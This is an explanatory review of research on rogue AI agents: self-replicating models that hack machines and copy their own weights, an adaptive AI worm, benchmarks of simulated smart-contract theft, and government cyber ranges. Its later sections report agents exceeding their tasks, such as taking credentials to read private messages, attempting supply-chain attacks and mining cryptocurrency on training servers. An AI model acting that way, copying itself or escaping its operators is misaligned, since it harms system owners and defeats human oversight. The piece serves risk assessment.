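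Opus 4.6 largely overcame the difficulty with copying. It gained control of 35 machines, got the weights onto all of them, started the server on 34 and got an answer from 29. Opus 4 had already broken in every time, so all of the improvement between the two models came from the copying stages. The same is true of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 gained control in 96% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 94%, so the rise in overall success rate from 0% to 33% came entirely from the stages after the break-in. The UK AI Security Institute had found the same late-stage weakness in its 2025 component tests. By February 2026 the best closed model that Palisade tested had mostly overcome it, at least on an undefended machine.

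For Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, breaking in was as much of an obstacle as copying, even though the target had an easy flaw and no defences. It gained control of the target in 28 of its 48 runs (58%) and finished the copy in 16 of those 28 (57%). It was the most successful open-weight model in the study and runs on a single A100 processor, so it is closer than Opus to what a rogue agent might use.

### Copies that made further copies

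To test whether the copies could spread further, Air and colleagues saved the exact state of successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and launched attacks from these snapshots on a new target with a different flaw. They call each such step a hop.

| | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Gained full control | 30 (64%) | 107 (94%) | 90 (96%) |
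| Working copies | 9 (19%) | 10 (9%) | 6 (6%) |
| Working copies per machine controlled | 30% | 9% | 7% |

The 9% and 6% are success rates for separate batches of runs, each started from a copy known to work, not the share of chains that survived to that point. If each copy had only one try at the next target, the chance of completing all three hops would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. The chance would be much higher if copies could keep trying.

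The success rate fell because copying failed more often after a break-in. The copies gained control more often on the later hops than on the first, though the targets differed and the later ones may have been easier to break into. Copying may have become harder because a copy had to reproduce an installation that another agent had improvised, instead of the tidy one that the researchers had built. The scoring may also have been stricter, because in chain runs the last milestone included launching the agent for the next hop.

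Refusals would have been a serious obstacle to a real chain. The model refused in 327 of 421 runs on the third hop, which the researchers attribute to a target's name appearing in the prompt. Counting those runs as failures gives a success rate of about 1.4%. A chain of unmodified models could end because one copy refused to continue, though a person who released an altered model would not have this problem.

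Palisade also ran one continuous chain outside containers. The researchers rented four virtual machines from different cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy, which then attacked the third machine. The researchers stopped the experiment once a working copy was running on the fourth, two hours and 41 minutes after the start. The hops took about 54 minutes on average, and each exploited a different flaw.

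This run shows that the process works over the ordinary internet without snapshots or human help between hops. Air and colleagues report a single demonstration and no success rate. At the 33% success rate the same model had in the container tests, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The researchers had also arranged for the same address to lead each copy to its next target, so no copy had to find one itself.

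Palisade has published a simulator that extends these results to a growing population of copies. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, it uses the measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. For Opus, it gives 13,000 copies after twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. This figure is hard to interpret because Opus installed Qwen in the tests. Every copy would therefore be Qwen, and Qwen3.5-122B's success rates were between 6% and 19%. The figure makes sense only for a model that can copy its own weights and hack as well as Opus 4.6 does.

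### What the targets lacked

The Palisade targets were easy in several ways, all of which Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each application had one simple flaw and none of the protections a company would normally add, such as a web firewall, limits on repeated requests, or software that detects intruders. Each application also exposed the login details for the machine it ran on. Real web applications rarely do this, so an attacker who gets into one usually needs several more steps to reach the operating system. The first milestones are therefore weak evidence of an agent's chances against a maintained server. Palisade regards the copying as its main contribution, and argues that other work already shows hacking ability improving.

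In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, two outside commentators accepted the results but played down their novelty. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agent had carried out a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more urgent concern than agents spreading by themselves. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another.

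The individual steps were familiar, but these agents found a different flaw on each machine, whereas a traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks.

The commentators also argued that moving models of hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious, and Watkins said that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, given the resources it needs. Size is a strong objection for the largest closed models but a weaker one for Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one processor and has a much smaller file than the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues add that large transfers of model files are routine on machine-learning servers, the kind an agent would need. Some of their agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen's weights unprompted from the public site Hugging Face, so nothing large had to travel between the two machines.

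The targets' hardware probably helped the agent most. Each target had graphics processors with enough memory for the model and enough disk space for its weights, and the agent knew where to find these machines. Palisade did not test whether an agent could find such machines itself, which its researchers expect to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an agent breaks into vulnerable machines at random, that a share f of them can run the model, and that the agent completes the copy on a share c of those. It then needs on average

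1 / (f × c)

break-ins for each working copy. Going from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 raised c from about 6% to 83%, which cuts the number of break-ins by a factor of 15. Further progress in copying can reduce it only slightly, because c cannot exceed 100%. If one vulnerable machine in a thousand had the right processors (a figure chosen only for illustration), even Opus 4.6 would need about 1,200 break-ins per copy. From here on, an agent would gain much more by finding the right machines, or by running a model that fits on a larger share of them.

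### A worm that shares its processors

A second group has tested a way for an agent to use machines that can't run the model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on a single A100. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there, creating a full replica. On other machines it made a partial copy by installing only the harness, which sent its requests to a machine that was running the model.

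The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines made up of Linux and Windows systems and simulated household and office devices. It had no advance information about the network or its flaws. On average, it gained administrative control of 23.1 machines and placed working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws.

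The worm put a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, so copying was not its main obstacle. The figure for Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's first hop was 30%. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. The worm's copies needed no weights on machines without a suitable processor, so there was much less to move and set up. Guan and colleagues had also designed their harness for this purpose, with separate stages for finding, attacking and copying, whereas Palisade used general-purpose software.

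Repeated attempts also helped. The researchers found that individual attacks often failed, but active copies could keep returning to a difficult machine until an attempt worked. A week of retries leaves much more room for failure than a single run against a single target, and it made a modest model look quite capable.

This design eases the shortage of graphics processors without removing it. A worm can spread to ordinary computers and use them to reach further targets, but all of its reasoning still has to run on the few machines with good processors, and each new copy adds to their load. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because requests move to another processor when one disappears, but this holds only while at least one such machine remains within reach. Their test also started with processors available, since the worm at first used machines outside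 the network that stood for victims it had already taken.

Like Palisade's targets, these machines were unrealistically weak. Each had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. Guan and colleagues note that in a real network the vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-protected ones, so the worm would have to find them. The work is a preprint still under peer review. The researchers have restricted access to the worm's code to prevent misuse, which also makes the results harder to check independently. Palisade has published its code and the records of its runs.

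## Simulated theft from smart contracts

An agent that couldn't find enough suitable machines to hijack might need money to rent them instead. The most direct way to get money by technical skill alone is probably to steal it from smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold cryptocurrency. People use these programs to swap currencies, lend and borrow, as they might use a bank or a payment company, but without staff handling the transactions.

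Smart contracts are in some respects unusually simple to steal from. An attacker can read a contract's code on the blockchain, and many projects also publish the human-readable source code so that users will trust them. The program holds the money, so the thief does not have to find a way from a hacked computer into a bank account. If the code allows a withdrawal, the blockchain carries it out without review by a clerk or fraud team. An agent could do all this without talking to anyone or posing as a person.

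Researchers can also estimate how much money such a theft would bring in, which is much harder to do for a break-in at an ordinary company. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that every computer in the network gets the same result from the same starting state and the same transactions. A researcher can therefore copy the blockchain as it stood at a given moment, let an agent attack the copy, and see how much it would have taken.

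### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark that scores agents by the dollar value of what they steal in simulation. They built it in a project run by Anthropic's fellows programme and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The benchmark contains 405 contracts from DefiHackLabs, a public catalogue of past attacks. All of them were attacked between 2020 and 2025 on the blockchains Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base.

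Each agent worked only on a local copy of the blockchain. It had the contract's source code, details of its balances, a command line, and the usual tools for testing contracts. It had 60 minutes to write a working exploit. An exploit counted if the agent ended with at least 0.1 ether or BNB (the currencies of these blockchains) more than it started with, a threshold that ruled out tiny trading gains.

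The researchers tested ten models and counted the best of eight attempts at each contract. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some models may have remembered the attacks, because many had been discussed online before the models' training ended. The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which they put at June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its cutoff, for $3.7 million.

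A year earlier, the best agents had exploited only 2% of the later contracts, for about $5,000 in simulated revenue. That revenue had therefore doubled roughly every 1.3 months. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to better tool use, better error recovery and longer sustained work, the general skills that METR's agents lacked in 2023. They expect the doubling to level off eventually.

Models also differed in how much they took once they had found a flaw, which a pass-or-fail score would not show. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus drained every pool of money that the flaw exposed.

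### Searching contracts that nobody had yet robbed

Somebody had already exploited a flaw in every contract in the benchmark, so the $550.1 million is weak evidence of what a thief could earn. A thief also has to pay for searching contracts that turn out to have no flaws. To measure this cost, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on recent contracts with no known flaws.

The researchers started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that had published source code and defined a token that had been traded in September and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Each agent had one attempt at each contract.

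Each agent found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated a user's reward also credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract failed to check who was entitled to certain fees. Exploiting both would have brought in $3,694, about $2,500 of it from the first. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476 in model usage fees, or $1.22 per contract.

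| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | Total | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of using the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Net profit | $218 | $109 |

The whole process, from search to working exploit, at least paid for itself without human help on individual contracts, but a 6% drop in revenue would have wiped out the profit. There were also only two finds. By chance, the same search might easily have turned up none or five, and the true cost per find could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. The accounts leave out the time the researchers spent building the harness. An agent released by somebody else might get the harness free but would still have to maintain it.

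Timing mattered more than the cost of the model. The first contract held much more money in June, when the same flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000. An agent that checked contracts continuously could have found the flaw then, but it would also have had to pay to recheck contracts as their balances changed.

Xiao and colleagues give good reasons to expect each flaw to cost less to find. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a thief could screen out many of those with cheap automatic checks before running a model. Better models will also find flaws that GPT-5 missed. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70%, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many exploits.

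Lower costs would not, however, increase the money in these contracts. Even if GPT-5 had been free to use, its search of six months' worth of new tokens on a major blockchain would have earned only $3,694. To earn much more, an agent would have to find more flaws per contract, search other blockchains, or attack richer targets than newly launched tokens.

### Competition for the same flaws

Other people also found both flaws that the agents discovered. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in the first contract, an anonymous hacker took it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a thief used it to steal about $1,000. An agent that stole the money immediately would have beaten both of them. But these hackers and others had probably emptied some flawed contracts before the agents started looking.

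Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, model this competition. Suppose that a thief and a defender use the same scanner, at a cost of c per contract, that a share ρ of contracts have an exploitable flaw, and that each side has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. If an exploit is worth V on average, the thief's expected profit per scan is

ρV/2 − c

and the thief breaks even when V = 2c/ρ. With a cost of $3 and one flawed contract in a thousand, that is $6,000. A defender who earns a 10% reward for reporting a flaw needs exploits worth $60,000 on average, so thieves can afford to search where paid defenders can't. The model leaves out the projects' own developers, who would lose the whole value of an exploit and so have good reason to spend a few dollars scanning a contract before releasing it.

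By the same reasoning, if n equally good searchers share the finds equally, each breaks even when V = nc/ρ. The results below use the figures from GPT-5's search, which found two flaws in 2,849 contracts at a cost of $1.22 per contract.

| Equally good searchers, including the agent | Average value per exploit needed to break even | The same if scans cost 70% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,740 | $520 |
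| 2 | $3,480 | $1,040 |
| 3 | $5,210 | $1,550 |
| 5 | $8,690 | $2,590 |

The exploits in the test were worth $1,847 on average, so a single equally good rival would have turned the small profit into a loss. At the lower cost, the same contracts could support three searchers but not four. Lower costs would help every searcher but also attract new ones, which would tend to push profits back down. A rogue agent would do well only if it was faster or more skilled than its rivals, or searched where they didn't. However, it could accept thinner margins than a human thief because it would have only its own upkeep to pay for.

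Gervais and Zhou also traced when the flaw first appeared in 19 past cases. In about half of those they could date, it stayed open for more than 24 days before anyone attacked. Their agent, A1, took between 6 and 34 minutes per run on average, depending on the model. In their simulations, if A1 started as soon as the flaw appeared, it finished before the historical attacker 86% to 89% of the time. The paper's abstract reports a fall to between 6% and 21% after a week's delay, but those figures also include the chance that the model finds no exploit at all. Without that chance, the figure is about 39%, so the agent would lose somewhat more than half of its opportunities by starting a week late. This calculation compares A1 with past attackers, and the gaps will be shorter if many people run similar agents.

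### What the large totals measure

In all of these tests, most of the money came from a few very rich contracts. Two of the 19 contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, made up 92% of SCONE-bench's $4.6 million. The other 17 averaged about $22,000. The doubling every 1.3 months therefore depends heavily on when models first exploited those two. A1, using several mid-2025 models, exploited 26 of 36 real contracts, including 17 of 27 in an existing benchmark called VERITE, for $9.33 million in total. One contract, Uranium, supplied $8.59 million of this, also 92%. The remaining 25 averaged about $30,000.

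An agent that relied on this kind of theft would go long periods without a profit and have a small chance of making a fortune. It could wait out the unprofitable periods if its replicas were in storage, but not if it had to pay for a server every month.

It's also unclear how much skill a large theft requires. Xiao and colleagues compared 48 contracts attacked in 2025 and found that the complexity of the code had almost no relation to the size of the loss, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. This might mean that contracts holding more money are no harder to rob, but the comparison leaves out those whose owners had paid for careful audits and which nobody could break into.

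The agents also started with far more money than a rogue agent would have. SCONE-bench gave each agent a million ether or BNB, and a million ether was worth over a billion dollars in 2025. A1 also started with large balances. Some exploits briefly need a lot of capital, for instance to shift the price of a token. Attackers can often use flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction without collateral, but these loans aren't available in every currency or size. The benchmarks don't show how many of their exploits would still have worked for an agent with an almost empty wallet.

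SCONE-bench leaves out attacks that relied on social engineering (deceiving people) or stolen keys. Three language models judged whether each past attack was within an agent's abilities, and the researchers settled their disagreements. Gervais and Zhou likewise excluded flaws that only someone with a private key or administrator's rights could use. These exclusions help in estimating what an agent could steal by purely technical means, but they make the benchmarks a poor guide to cryptocurrency theft as a whole, in which human thieves rely heavily on deception and stolen keys. Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own, but their evidence supports this only for the attacks left in the catalogue after the exclusions.

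Finally, a contract counted towards the 207 if any of ten models exploited it in any of eight tries. This is a fair way to find the limits of what the models could do, and a thief with a known target could also try many times with several models. But a thief searching thousands of contracts, nearly all of them secure, would have to pay for the repeated attempts on each one.

### Newer models and harder conditions

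CyberChainBench (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) covers newer models and more cases. It draws on 541 past attacks across nine blockchains and uses 200 of them to test exploitation. Agents had 30 minutes per case and could check how much profit each attempt made. An agent's score is the share of the original attacker's profit that it reproduced, capped at 100% per case and averaged over all cases.

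| Model | Average share of the attacker's profit | Total taken | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |

GPT-5.5 spent less than $500 to take $57.4 million, but again only because the researchers had pointed it at contracts known to be vulnerable. The totals are also as skewed as in the earlier tests. GPT-5.4 took less than half as much money as GPT-5.5, although it recovered almost exactly the same average share. Across the whole collection, the median attacker made $49,000, while the mean was $2.1 million.

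The last row matters most for a rogue agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, and it came fairly close to the best closed models at a much lower price. An agent that hosted a model of this size itself would pay for several processors instead of the listed fee.

The researchers told these agents which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, to test exploitation separately from discovery. They also switched off the models' safety filters where they could. In a separate test, agents had to identify both the function and the type of flaw themselves, and the best agent, again GPT-5.5, got both right in 37.5% of cases. An agent that had to find the flaw before exploiting it would probably recover well under 43.7% of the attackers' profits.

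The models may also have remembered some of the attacks from their training data. Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on attacks from before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones. Some of the attacks from 2025 may have been in the newer models' training data too, in which case the true drop on unseen contracts would be larger. Huang and colleagues treat the later attacks as falling after every model's knowledge cutoff, but that seems unlikely because Xiao and colleagues put the cutoff of Opus 4.5, an older model, at June 2025.

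Another benchmark, EVMbench, comes from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. According to Peng and colleagues, it contains 120 flaws from past auditing contests. The best agent found 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a smaller selection. The developers concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle. Hints also made a large difference on this benchmark. GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when a hint identified the broken mechanism, and to 95.8% with more detailed guidance.

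Peng and colleagues tested whether these results would hold on flaws that no model could have seen. They collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, when all the tested models were already available. Each of five agents, including one running Claude Opus 4.6, had six hours per case and a copy of the blockchain from just before the attack, but no hints. The agents had to obtain the tokens they needed and finish with a profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. In a separate test on the same cases, the best agent found 13 of the 20 flaws with usable results, so finding the flaw was not the main obstacle on these contracts. Agents often gave up after several failed transactions, misjudged how the contract depended on others, or couldn't put the necessary steps together.

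This result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that had been attacked after its cutoff. The gap is too large to be chance. The SCONE-bench agents started with a huge balance and had eight attempts, while Peng's agents had one attempt each and used models through a reseller, which may have affected the models' quality. Oddly, Peng's agents also failed on all six cases where the flaw lay in a single function and nearly every agent had spotted it. That suggests that much of the trouble lay in obtaining tokens and dealing with the test environment. A real thief would have similar trouble, but could build a harness to deal with it. Peng did the work as an intern at BlockSec, a security firm that also employs Zhou and benefits if human auditors remain necessary. The zero therefore probably understates what a well-equipped agent could steal,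 especially since GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had already found and exploited two new flaws in simulation in October 2025. But it's good evidence that scores on prepared cases overstate what an agent with ordinary tools can steal from a contract it has never seen.

Defenders can also make the search more expensive. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, split contracts across several blockchain addresses, so that an agent must work out how the parts fit together before it can look for a flaw. They tested three agents on 387 contracts with known flaws, in an environment based on SCONE-bench. The defence reduced the share of cases in which the agents correctly identified the flaw from 23.5% to 6.6%. If actual exploits fell by the same proportion, each one would cost a thief about 3.6 times as much, which would roughly cancel the 70% saving that Xiao and colleagues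 measured across four generations of models. However, the defence protects only contracts that are released with it, so most existing contracts would remain as exposed as before.

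## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Anyone can read the code that controls the money in a smart contract, so a thief may need only one flaw. Most other valuable targets have more layers of protection. A company usually keeps its best processors, cloud accounts and payment systems well inside its network. An intruder who breaks into the public website still has to find those systems, collect login details, move from machine to machine and gain administrator rights. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can do all of this in one run, and most of the evidence below comes from ranges built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

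### The Last Ones

AISI's test range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes).

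In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

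Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better on this range. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 10% to 60%, and six with about 30% to 80%. The stronger evidence of progress is that two models from different companies finished a range that no model had finished before April.

If the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, an agent that completes all of them in 30% of attempts must succeed at each step about 96% of the time, including retries. Completing them all in 60% of attempts requires about 98%. An agent with the 96% rate would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so a few hard steps late in the sequence, or the token limit, probably stopped it more often than a constant risk of failure at every step did.

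AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

A self-hosting agent would more likely run an open-weight model, and those did worse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come close to the best closed models at exploiting smart contracts, did worse here than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AISI's single-skill exercises,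 open models trailed closed ones by only four or five months. That suggests long attacks are harder for them than short ones, although AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain such a long task.

The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' listed prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the steps where it usually failed.

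### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI also calculates a time horizon for hacking, similar to METR's for software but set at an 80% chance of success. The tasks are separate exercises in which the model must find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Leaving out any one model still gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

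The exercises are also becoming too easy to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows in the ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI adds that the trend does not show how well these skills would work against defended systems. For estimating what a rogue agent could seize, the trend mainly shows that results more than a few months old are likely to be too low.

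### A hardened network

The Last Ones contains a planted route, so an agent can finish by finding and following the weaknesses its designers left. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route and much stronger security. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, which include separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

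AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
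| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 75% on this network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

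How the Astra models succeeded is as important as their score. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments to test them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent that can do its own research has many more possible targets than one that can only attack networks with weaknesses it already recognises.

However, a set-up error made the network less secure than AISI had intended. The models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which let them skip a layer the range was meant to test. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. On the other hand, AISI thinks better harnesses or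 larger budgets could improve the results, according to Help Net Security.

Other tests show that some targets remain out of reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite". In a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

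A break-in to Zero Energy cost $168, about a tenth of the cost per flaw in GPT-5's search of smart contracts. But a successful exploit of a smart contract yields money immediately, whereas an agent that takes control of a company's network gains only what it can find and use there. It could use ordinary office computers to store copies of itself and launch further attacks, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did, but few of those computers could run a strong model.

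### From ranges to defended networks

AISI's ranges mostly leave out the first break-in. The agent in The Last Ones already has access to the network, and the agents in Zero Energy had some access by accident. This omission may matter less than it seems. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote-access services. Only phishing always requires the attacker to deceive someone, so an agent with no social skills would still have several ways in. However, the 88% figure doesn't measure how often each one works.

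The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Zero Energy adds automatic protection on individual machines but has no security team to investigate and respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

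Real defenders would have had time to respond, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15 hours and its fastest took more than five. Being noticed afterwards would also hurt a rogue agent more than a thief who copies files and leaves, because an agent that wants computing power has to keep its access for weeks or months. None of these ranges measures how long an agent can keep its access.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also cites the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a cyber-range score as a forecast of damage. It is weaker as evidence about rogue agents, because people could use GPT-5.5 only through a company able to monitor and block them. Nobody would have that control over an agent running an altered open-weight model. According to Help Net Security,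 Haigh expects open models to roughly match Astra's hacking skill during 2027.

AISI has also run one exercise in a cloud environment with real monitoring. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its engineers had several models attack a separate copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal login details. Several models found and exploited critical flaws that AISI hadn't known about. One model linked five steps into an attack that reached other users' data and running programs for less than £150. The engineers found the same underlying flaw both when an agent worked alone and when a security researcher guided the model.

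A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected network traffic. Whether an organisation notices such agents could therefore depend on which alarm system it uses. The exercise gives little evidence about whether a security team would have stopped them, because AISI staff were running it.

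Most of the flaws were in how AISI had set up its platform, and none of the results show that a model could break into Amazon itself. Large cloud providers own a great many of the processors an agent would want, but they can also afford skilled security teams, which the ranges leave out. Neglected small networks are much more like The Last Ones, and the best models can probably take over many of them already. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. But small networks rarely contain the hardware an agent would need. The most promising target is probably a badly secured customer account at a large provider, because it gives access to the provider's processors while its security depends partly on the customer.

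### Actions outside the assigned task

In all these exercises, the researchers told the agent to attack, but agents sometimes go beyond what they were asked to do. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation, reviewers or automated checks flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, though, and in one case it extracted a service's login details and used them to read private messages. Such cases suggest that a capable agent may take access nobody gave it, but they don't suggest that it wanted to survive or copy itself.

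Socket also reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in an AISI evaluation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra targeted simulated versions of the people who maintain freely available software. Such attacks would be useful to a rogue agent because tampered software can reach many machines without a separate break-in to each. They may also require the agent to deceive a maintainer, so they are less purely technical than the attacks in the ranges. Although the maintainers in this test were simulated, agents in another AISI evaluation took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

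## What AI agents have taken on live systems

Agents have also taken things from real companies, and from strangers who had never agreed to a test. In the best-documented cases, most of them from 2026, an agent was doing a task set by an AI company or a testing institute and went further than its operators intended. The operators could still switch it off, so none of these was a rogue agent in the full sense. But the targets and their defences were real, and nobody had prepared them for the agent. The relevance of each case to an agent without an owner depends on the agent's task, what it took and for how long, who noticed, and whether it got any use out of what it took beyond finishing the task.

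### Processors and servers

In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* that an agent had used their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The agent ran on ROME, a model they were training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

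The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with times when the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the actions that led to it. Mining was not requested in any prompt or needed for any task. In one episode the agent also opened a connection to an outside address, through which somebody could have controlled the server remotely.

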